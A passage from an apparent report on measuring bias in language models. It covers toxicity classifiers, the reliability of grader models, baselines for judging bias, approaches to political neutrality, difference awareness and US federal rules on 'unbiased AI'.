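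Scores can also depend on the language of the text. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that it wrongly rates German text as more toxic than text in other languages. A chatbot that was equally polite in every language could therefore get worse toxicity scores in German.

Some researchers also used the toxicity score to measure things it wasn't designed for, such as political incivility. On tweets by members of Congress, its F1 score against human judgments of incivility was at most 0.33 at any cut-off. Jigsaw didn't document who had labelled the training data or what instructions they had followed in practice, so outside researchers could measure such errors but not trace their causes.

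### Silent retraining and the closure

Jigsaw updated Perspective without giving each version a number that researchers could cite. When one team rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring the 37 models in HELM changed their ranking. A model could therefore look less toxic than an older one only because someone had tested it later.

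Researchers will be unable to repeat any of these measurements once Perspective closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw, which runs the service, stopped considering new requests for access in February and isn't helping users move to another tool. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, a replication study from May 2026, still relied on Perspective while acknowledging the tool's possible bias against African-American English.

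Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets and released the results. They recorded the time of every query in place of a version number. Researchers can score the same snippets with a replacement tool and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. But the archive won't include scores for text that models write in 2027, so researchers won't be able to place those models on the old scale directly.

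Evaluators now have several alternatives, each with its own problems.

| Tool | Advantage | Problem for measuring bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detoxify | Open software | Learned from Jigsaw's data, treats swearing as toxic whatever the tone, and covers seven languages |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free, with 13 categories | OpenAI can change the model without changing the name researchers use for it |
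| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Researchers can keep a copy and write their own definition of harm | Two teams may write different definitions and get scores that aren't comparable |

Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers that researchers have calibrated and whose versions are fixed.

### Subtracting a tool's bias

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SAGED*, tried to remove a classifier's bias by subtraction. They had GPT-4o write an article about an invented country, turned it into 75 questions, and replaced the country's name with those of the G20 countries. They then calculated

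corrected score = score of the model's answer − score of the reference text

If a sentiment classifier rates a text 0.05 lower whenever it mentions Russia, the same 0.05 should appear in both scores and cancel out.

For each country, they found the share of answers that scored above the overall average, then divided the lowest share by the highest. A rule of thumb from American employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of bias. The correction lowered the ratio for the model Mistral only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.78, but this put it below that threshold. Subtraction also works only if the classifier makes the same error on both texts. If it misjudges Russia only in emotional passages, an unemotional reference text won't reveal the error.

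### When graders agree

Grader models can follow a detailed definition of bias, which makes them more flexible than Perspective. Researchers usually check them by testing whether two graders give the same verdict. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the even-handedness test, including its own answers, Anthropic had other models grade a subsample. Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, people agreed with each other on 85%.

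The 92% is less impressive than it sounds because most pairs pass. The six models in the test had an average score of about 90%. If two graders each passed a random 90% of pairs, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Here it would be about (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56, which is moderate.

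The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic checked by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite but avoided the request, for instance by saying only that the issue was complex. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was much more persuasive. Claude marked both kinds of pair as failing. This seems closer to Anthropic's criteria, which include similar depth and evidence. But a company that had used GPT-5 as the grader would probably have reported a better score for Llama 4 from the same answers and instructions.

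*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026) found the same kind of difference in a larger test. It collected arguments for and against 14 topics from 11 models in 16 languages, and had three graders assess the same pairs of arguments. The graders rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the pairs even-handed, so the strictest found five times as many uneven pairs as the most lenient. All three agreed on which topics were worst and which side the models favoured. This supports using graders to compare topics, but a score of 95% from one grader may be no better than 90% from another.

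High overall agreement between graders can also hide disagreement on a single topic. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two graders gave the same label to 93.9% of answers, and their stance scores had a correlation of 0.92 overall but only 0.40 on gun control. The graders differed most in their labels on climate change, where they often disagreed about whether stating the scientific consensus as fact counts as taking a position.

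### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Two graders can agree because they are both right or because they make the same mistake. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, tested this with a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced control text. They chose graders that had seemed to differ politically, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The graders' verdicts were very consistent in the main test, with kappas from 0.84 to 0.91, but they gave the balanced text an average score of +15.5, and their scores for it hardly differed.

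If +15.5 is the real neutral point, Claude's score of +25 is only about 9 points left of neutral, and Grok's −8 is about 23 points right of it. One control text isn't enough to justify moving the neutral point, since the text itself may have leaned slightly left. Grading 50 texts that readers from both parties had approved as balanced would show whether the graders or the control text caused the +15.5 score.

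*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate news segments from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative). On 250 segments, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. This is strong evidence that GPT-4o put the segments in roughly the right order but, as with Rozado's phrase counts, a high correlation doesn't show that the neutral point is in the right place.

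Graders may also treat strong opinions as milder than they are. Kotte tested three small models on a set of tweets, 67.5% of which human labelers had marked as opposing abortion. The models put that figure between 28% and 44% and classified too many tweets as neutral. A grader that made this error would make one-sided answers look balanced. Those models are far weaker than current graders, so the size of the error probably doesn't apply to current graders.

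Another possible error is confusing tone with ideology. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that for articles about elections, the tone towards the topic had a significant effect on the ideology labels assigned by two models without special training, but not on those assigned by people. The estimated effects were all small, though, and the difference between people and models could be due to chance.

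*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models apply international law to different countries, combined several checks. Its main grader, Claude Opus 4.5, compared pairs of answers about identical acts by different countries. On 50 pairs, agreement measured by kappa was 0.75 between two people but only 0.50 between Claude and the people. Half of those pairs were chosen to be difficult. On the half chosen at random, Claude's kappa with the people was 0.69, compared with 0.81 between the people. A second grader, GLM-4.7, found more bias than Claude did in every model but ranked the models in almost the same order.

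The study also hid the countries' names and had Claude grade the answers again. The scores changed only slightly more than when Claude regraded the original text, which suggests that Claude's own views of the countries had little effect. Hiding names is also useful when a label says which model wrote a text. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 points higher when the label named a rival model as the author, while Gemini scored another text 0.28 points lower when the label named a rival. Graders don't always favour their own company's work, and a researcher can't predict whether a label will raise or lower the score.

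Combining several people's ratings can make a grader look better than it is. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people rated the stance of 200 answers, and the average correlation between two of them was 0.77. A fourth person who was just as consistent would have a correlation of about 0.84 with the average of the three, because averaging reduces the effect of each person's quirks. A grader that reached 0.84 would therefore be about as good as one more person, but it would seem to beat the human figure of 0.77. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found a similar problem with graders of software documentation. Pooling the human ratings made the graders look as good as people on items where the people disagreed.

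### A validation routine

Before scoring anything, the researcher should fix the tool's version, the prompt and any cut-off, and plan to save every raw result. An open model that the researcher can download is safest. With an online service, it helps to score the same few hundred texts at the start and end of the study. If the scores differ, the tool may have changed.

The next step is to label a sample by hand, with enough cases from each group and language to measure error rates separately. The sample has to be drawn from the model's outputs, because a sample of the names the tool found would leave out the ones it missed. At the usual 80% power, detecting a difference in recall between 95% and 80% takes about 73 mentions per group, and detecting one between 95% and 90% takes about 430. The mentions should cover many different names, because repeated mentions of one name mostly test how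 the tool handles that name.

Two careful people will usually agree about names but may disagree about political slant. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) points out that people with different ideologies can interpret the same text differently, so raters should come from both sides of the dispute. They should work without seeing the tool's labels or each other's. The researcher should compare the grader with each side separately before averaging. If a grader's agreement is 0.85 with liberal raters and 0.55 with conservative ones, the average of 0.70 hides the most important result, which is the gap between them. The same applies to race and religion, where the grader's agreement can vary by group, as OpenAI found for Hispanic names.

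Researchers should also test graders on texts whose correct grades are known, including several balanced ones. When a grader compares two answers, the researcher should present them in both orders and hide the names of the models. Where the task allows, the researcher can also hide the names of parties or countries.

A second tool from a different developer should score at least part of the data. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) used two tools to guess gender from names and found they disagreed on 13.2% of Persian names but only 3.5% of English ones. The researchers settled the Persian disagreements using Iran's official register of names. Where no such register exists, people have to check the disputed cases and some of those where the tools agree.

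If the group difference remains after the correction for recall and appears with both tools, the tools probably did not cause it. If it appears with only one tool, the researcher should publish both results and describe the difference as unresolved.

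## Separating bias from legitimate differences of viewpoint

If a difference remains after a researcher has corrected for the tools' errors, someone still has to decide whether it is bias. That decision depends on the baseline, and sensible people can choose different baselines.

### Six baselines for one nurse

In the invented example of a hundred stories about a nurse, 92 of the main characters were women. The table compares that share with six baselines, whose figures are also invented.

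| Baseline | Value in this example | How 92% compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal treatment | 50% women, as for any other job | 42 points too high |
| Population share | 88% of the country's nurses are women | About right |
| Factual record | 70% of the nurses at the hospital in the story are women | 22 points too high |
| Public opinion | Adults in a survey would, on average, like 60% of fictional nurses to be women | 32 points too high |
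| Expert opinion | A panel of education researchers recommends 40% to 60% | At least 32 points too high |
| Users' perceptions | A quarter of readers call the stories stereotyped | No target share, but some readers object |

The right baseline depends on the use. For a story set in a hospital, the factual record applies only if the hospital is real. Experts can say whether stories affect children's ideas about jobs, but they have no special authority over what fiction should aim for. Public opinion varies by country and decade, and a majority can be wrong about facts.

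A population share can only be matched across many stories, but a model writes them one at a time. If it always makes the most likely choice, 100% of its nurses will be women, even though no single story looks odd. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* also warns that relying only on real-world data may amplify the inequalities in that data.

The same study shows that a model can pass one test and fail another. When asked to invent profiles of people, GPT-4o-mini made nearly all of them liberal, whatever their race. It treated racial groups equally, but the profiles matched the American population very poorly.

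Wang and colleagues would call the nurse prompt a "correlation" test, because it doesn't specify whether the story should show the world as it is or as it ought to be. More than half of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed also left this unspecified. They recommend testing questions of fact separately from questions of value, because improving a model's answers to one kind can make its answers to the other worse. For example, a model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then denied it after the researchers told it to be unbiased. A publisher that wanted more male nurses in its stories could therefore make its chatbot give wrong answers about the nursing workforce.

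### If neutrality has no definition

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* that researchers should stop measuring political bias. Bias in statistics is the difference between an estimate and the truth, but in politics it means a departure from neutrality. They argue that political bias can't be well defined because neutrality isn't.

They instead measure ideology, meaning a pattern of expressed positions. They had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills as if they were members of Congress, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases as if they were justices, and answer 46 survey questions as if they were voters. They then placed the models on the same scales as real legislators, justices and voters. Legislators who usually vote the same way are close together on such a scale, so a researcher can report which politicians a model resembles without deciding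 which position is neutral.

The models' overall scores looked fairly moderate because strong positions on different topics cancelled out. The same model could be further left than strong Democrats on one topic and further right than strong Republicans on another. Using public opinion as a baseline can therefore be misleading, since a model can match the average voter overall but be far from that voter on every issue.

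The best objection is that a concept can be useful without an agreed definition. Economists disagree about how to define poverty, but they can state a definition and count the people who meet it. People can also recognise some unfairness without locating the political centre, such as when a chatbot writes jokes about one party's leader but refuses to write them about the other's.

Aldahoul and colleagues could reply that this comparison assumes the two leaders are alike in the ways that matter. That assumption is plausible for jokes, but less so for questions about scandals, since one leader may have had more of them. Their argument is a good reason not to report a model's distance from "neutral" as if it were an objective measurement, but a weaker reason to stop calling it bias when a model treats similar cases unequally.

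The researchers also tested whether a model's positions influence people. Voters moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards a model's position after discussing a policy with it, but the effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Without that instruction, they found no effect and could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided beforehand would matter. A model's lean on an ideological scale is therefore weak evidence that one ordinary conversation with it will change a user's mind.

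### Eight ways to be roughly neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) agree in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that perfect neutrality is out of reach. A moderate position is still a position, and saying nothing can help whichever side is already stronger. Defining neutrality by effects or intentions doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can predict all the effects of an answer or fully know a developer's intentions.

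But they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies these to the question of whether Denver should cap rents.

| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It gives a related fact, such as the average rent | The fact may seem to endorse a side |
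| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as partial | The answer may still mislead |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers every user in the same way | The shared answer may lean |
| Reflective neutrality | It gives each user an answer that matches their politics | Users see fewer opposing views |
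| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | Knowing about a bias doesn't stop it from influencing people |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different leanings | Most current models lean the same way |

A critic could object that no one can approach a neutral point that doesn't exist. Some of the techniques also conflict with each other. A chatbot that supports the rent cap when talking to liberals and opposes it when talking to conservatives achieves reflective neutrality but violates uniform neutrality.

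Fisher and colleagues argue that the right technique depends on the context, and they compare the eight options on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. They judge that reflective neutrality fails on fairness. It seems clearer to treat the eight techniques as separate policies than as better or worse approximations of a single ideal. A researcher can then name the policy a chatbot is supposed to follow and test whether it does.

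### The range of reasonable views

The idea of reasonable pluralism comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people in a free society will always hold conflicting but reasonable views. Fisher and colleagues relate it to "Overton pluralism", which their co-author Taylor Sorensen and others proposed in 2024. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable at a given time.

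To measure this kind of pluralism, a researcher could list the reasonable views on a question and calculate

coverage = reasonable views presented / reasonable views on the list

If there are four reasonable views on rent caps and an answer presents three, its coverage is 0.75. But a model could get perfect coverage by presenting every view anyone has ever held, so the researcher also needs to measure what share of the presented views are reasonable. An answer with all four reasonable views and four absurd ones would score 1.00 for coverage but 0.50 on this second measure.

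The most serious objection to pluralism is false balance, which means presenting a poorly supported view as the equal of a well-supported one. A small experiment by Fisher and colleagues suggests that the risk is real. They turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they thought a model should answer directly. GPT-4o did so 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question another 17%.

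For 3,000 prompts about contested political opinions, the researchers wanted models to present several views, and GPT-4o did so 99% of the time. However, GPT-4o also labelled all the answers, and human annotators agreed on only 75% of the sample they checked. The models are old, so the figures are more useful as an illustration than as a guide to current chatbots.

Defenders of pluralism can reply that it covers only reasonable disagreement, so a false claim about the shape of the Earth has no right to equal space. This answers the objection in easy cases but not in hard ones. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that their own decision process is difficult to apply to the question of whether human activity causes climate change. Ideas outside the Overton window can also turn out to be right, as the abolition of slavery did. A chatbot can partly make up for giving such ideas less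 space by explaining them to anyone who asks.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a numerical rule for identifying live disputes. A question qualifies if at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. One advantage is that researchers can apply the rule before seeing any output. But the rule is based on public opinion rather than evidence, so a settled fact can qualify. If 30% of one party believed that a safe vaccine was dangerous and 30% of the other believed it was safe, the vaccine's safety would count as a live dispute. The rule works better if researchers first check separately for settled facts.

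The post also shows that a test of whether a model can present several views has to give it enough room to do so. It describes a rerun of a *Washington Post* test that required ChatGPT to answer political questions in at most 30 words. Without that limit, 62% of the answers gave only left-leaning arguments, and without any of the test's standing instructions, 34% did.

### When groups should get different answers

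Equal treatment can be wrong when the facts differ between groups. Wang and colleagues mention that Claude described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women, when they weren't. To test for such mistakes, they wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them alike. They scored ten models on two measures:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

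contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions)

where an unwarranted distinction is one made between groups that the model should have treated alike. Suppose a set has 1,000 questions of each kind. A model makes the correct distinction on 600 of the first 1,000 and an unwarranted one on 200 of the others. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600 / 800 = 0.75. If it always distinguished, and always picked the right group when there was one, the scores would be 1.00 and 0.50. The second score is needed to catch a model that sees differences everywhere.

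Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on either of the new measures, difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models did better on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. Prompts that told models to be unbiased usually lowered difference awareness. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised it but lowered contextual awareness.

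A reader could object that half of the benchmark depends on contested values. For instance, some questions are scored on the assumption that mistaking a Muslim for a terrorist is more harmful than mistaking an atheist for one. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally harmful would score zero on those questions without being wrong about any fact.

Wang and colleagues reply that they state these values openly, that users can choose the tests they agree with, and that nobody should average the results into a single score. This is a good answer as long as people who cite the scores also state the values. The objection doesn't apply to the other half, which covers topics like employment law and the religious makeup of countries.

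Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models often recognise a relevant difference but default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether the situation justified treating the groups differently before answering the question. This method produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

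In several models, researchers switched off small groups of units that seemed to represent one of two principles, recognizing differences between groups or treating groups equally. Switching off the group-difference units lowered difference awareness by about 17% on average, and switching off the equal-treatment units lowered correct equal-treatment answers by about 35%. This supports the idea that the models contain both principles but don't always use the right one.

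However, the 28 wins are only for difference awareness, a score that a model can also raise by making more distinctions everywhere. Zhang and colleagues used only the value-based half of the benchmark. The results show that a two-step prompt can bring a model closer to the benchmark's values, which is an improvement only for people who share them.

### What readers perceive

Andrew Hall of Stanford, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer of Stanford asked 10,007 Americans to judge the political slant of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The participants compared answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and they provided 180,126 evaluations in total (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

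*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and they saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Elon Musk's xAI came second, a result that is more credible, given Musk's politics, because the answers were anonymous.

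Readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This is hard to reconcile with the report that Democrats saw a slant in seven companies' models and Republicans in all eight, since both groups must then have seen a slant in at least one of these two companies' models. Perhaps independents pulled the average towards neutral, or some of the slants were too small to be significant. All these models predate May 2025, so the ranking may not apply to current ones.

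The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. Readers found the new answers less slanted and of higher quality, and said they would be more likely to use a model that gave such answers. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans. The neutral answers used words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance" more often. A Google model, for example, acknowledged the disagreement over the death penalty and gave strong arguments for both sides.

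These perceptions are good evidence that many models sounded left-leaning. Democrats had little reason to invent a slant towards their own party, so their agreement with Republicans makes the finding more credible. Many of the topics were also disputes about values, and ratings on those topics are hard to dismiss as a reaction to unwelcome facts.

Readers' perceptions don't prove bias. They can mistake an accurate answer for a partisan one, and they can't notice a missing argument they have never heard. They may also describe an answer as left-leaning without thinking it unfair. Hall acknowledges that people may not always perceive facts as neutral, and that some facts and principles matter more than appearing neutral.

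A neutral tone can be misleading too. A chatbot that called the roundness of the Earth a complex question with careful thinkers on both sides might sound balanced, but it would be wrong. The death-penalty result therefore doesn't show that the same instruction would improve answers to factual questions. A researcher could test this by adding questions with known answers and checking whether accuracy falls when perceived slant falls. Hall and his co-authors planned to study topics on which the facts are clear.

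### What the US government requires

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order Donald Trump signed in July 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to the public.

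Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet this condition by publishing the model's system prompt, evaluations or similar documents. If it breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem, it must pay for the model's removal.

The order's broad definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which few people would defend, but also using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many social scientists use in their research. Critics can therefore argue that the rule is itself partisan, since it names only dogmas associated with the left. Supporters can reply that the general wording covers every ideology and that the order names the one that had caused the problem. One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race of historical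 figures, including the Founding Fathers. Wang and colleagues, whose politics seem very different from the order's, criticise the same kind of error, and the factual record supports both criticisms.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies and gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their policies. Its definition of neutrality keeps the phrase "ideological dogmas" but drops "such as DEI". Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased output from a vendor. They may also request the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, but the memo doesn't set a passing score. Hickok (2026) objects that the memo allows vendors to evaluate themselves and does little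 to scrutinise existing contracts.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) gave a definition that is easier to test. By default, a system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", but it may take a side if the user explicitly asks it to. Contractors must test for bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and check compliance every year. If a contractor doesn't correct a violation, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

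The order's rule for developers concerns what they intended, while the department's concerns what the system does. A model that leans left because of its training text, though nobody intended it to, could comply with the first rule and violate the second. If an agency takes the department's wording literally, it also conflicts with the truth-seeking principle, which requires a model to disfavour the belief that vaccines cause autism, even though that belief is a viewpoint. The two principles are compatible only if someone first decides which questions have factual answers.

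Other agencies have followed. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, used the order's phrase about dogmas in a draft contract clause in March 2026 (Venable, 2026, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*). Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies objected to parts of a revised version, and the disputed points included the unbiased AI principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency's rules took effect on October 19 with some of the changes industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon issued its own guidance the same month.

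### Five questions to ask about a difference

None of these theories or rules can classify every difference, but together they suggest a sequence of tests.

1. **Is there a settled fact?** If there is, the researcher should compare the answer with it and not expect an opposing view. A fact is settled if well-informed people who disagree about politics would still accept the evidence. True statements can still be one-sided, so the researcher also has to check what the answer leaves out.
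2. **Did the user ask for one side?** A one-sided answer is appropriate if the user asked for a persuasive essay, but not if they asked which side was right.
3. **Does the asymmetry survive reversal?** The researcher swaps the parties, groups or positions and runs the prompt again. Faulborn and colleagues, for example, paired a statement praising leaders who ignore parliament with one praising leaders who work with it. A model that agrees with both is agreeable rather than authoritarian.
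4. **Would each side recognise its own view?** The researcher shows the model's account of each position to people who hold it. Some people will reject any summary, so it helps to compare their approval with their approval of a summary by a person from their own side.
5. **Did the researcher declare the baseline beforehand?** With six baselines available, almost any result can look biased or fair. A researcher who chooses the baseline after seeing the results should repeat the test on new output.

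The evidence for bias is strongest when a model gets settled facts wrong in a way that consistently hurts one group. Where there is no settled fact, the evidence is strongest when the model takes a side without being asked, the difference in treatment remains after the groups or positions in the prompt are swapped, and people on one side don't recognise their own view in the model's account of it.

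### The questions applied to five cases

For political bias, one prompt in the Stanford study asked whether to keep or abolish the death penalty. According to Harrison, a model from Alibaba recommended abolition because execution leaves no second chance, and it didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. The question is mainly one of values, and the prompt didn't ask for a case against the penalty. If the researcher had declared balanced coverage as the baseline, the answer would fail because it omits supporters' reasons. To show that the model is biased, the researcher would have to ask many times, reverse the order of "keep" and "abolish", and find that it still favors abolition.

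Gemini's suggestion that Benedict Cumberbatch play the last emperor of China is a possible case of cultural bias. The emperor's ethnicity is a settled fact, but it doesn't determine who should play him, because theatres sometimes cast actors without regard to race. A more informative test is to also ask Gemini for actors to play Winston Churchill. If the suggestions include Chinese actors, Gemini may be disregarding ethnicity in general. If they include only British actors, ethnicity is restricting the casting of British roles but not Chinese ones, which is much stronger evidence of a Western default. The baseline could be that the same casting rule applies to every country.

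For gender bias, the reference letters for Kelly and Joseph are a good example of where to expect equal treatment, because both are 22-year-old students at the same university. No facts about them would justify praising her teamwork and his leadership, and the user didn't ask for different letters. The researcher should swap the names, generate several hundred letters and count the words about leadership. If whichever student has the man's name gets more of these words, the difference has survived reversal. The fourth question needs adapting because a letter doesn't present a side, so the researcher could ask women who have led student projects whether such a letter would describe them fairly.

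In one possible case of religious bias, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user about the "failed prophecies" of Jehovah's Witnesses and the harm that former members reported. Anyone can check whether a predicted date passed without the predicted event, but it is harder to establish how many members suffer harm. The user wanted the model's thoughts, so a relevant warning is acceptable. For the reversal, the researcher would ask the model about moves into other religions whose former members report similar harm, and about a Witness who wants to become Jewish. The declared baseline could be that the model mentions a problem in any religion only when the evidence meets a stated standard. If the model warns only about the Witnesses, it is biased even if every sentence is true. Witnesses might dislike the description but still recognise the events in it. If they said that it misstated their beliefs,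 the warning would fail the fourth test.

Bias is hardest to separate from legitimate disagreement in the case of race. Wang and colleagues wrote, and Zhang and colleagues reused, a question about whether there should be an effort to raise the share of Black Americans or White Americans among college teachers, or neither. The expected answer is Black Americans. They are underrepresented in this job, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should make a special effort to change it. A model that chooses "neither" may be ignoring a real disadvantage or applying the principle that employers should disregard race.

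Reversing the question can show which principle a model follows. Suppose White Americans are underrepresented in the job instead. A model that favours whichever group is underrepresented will now choose White Americans, while one that applies a rule against racial preferences will choose "neither" both times. If a model chooses Black Americans for the first job and "neither" for the second, its answers are unequal, but they may still follow Rawls's principle of giving priority to the least advantaged. Multiple-choice answers don't include the reasons for any of these views, so the fourth question requires a longer answer.

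Wang and colleagues declared their baseline, so their score fairly measures agreement with it. A federal buyer applying the executive order might give the same answer the opposite score.
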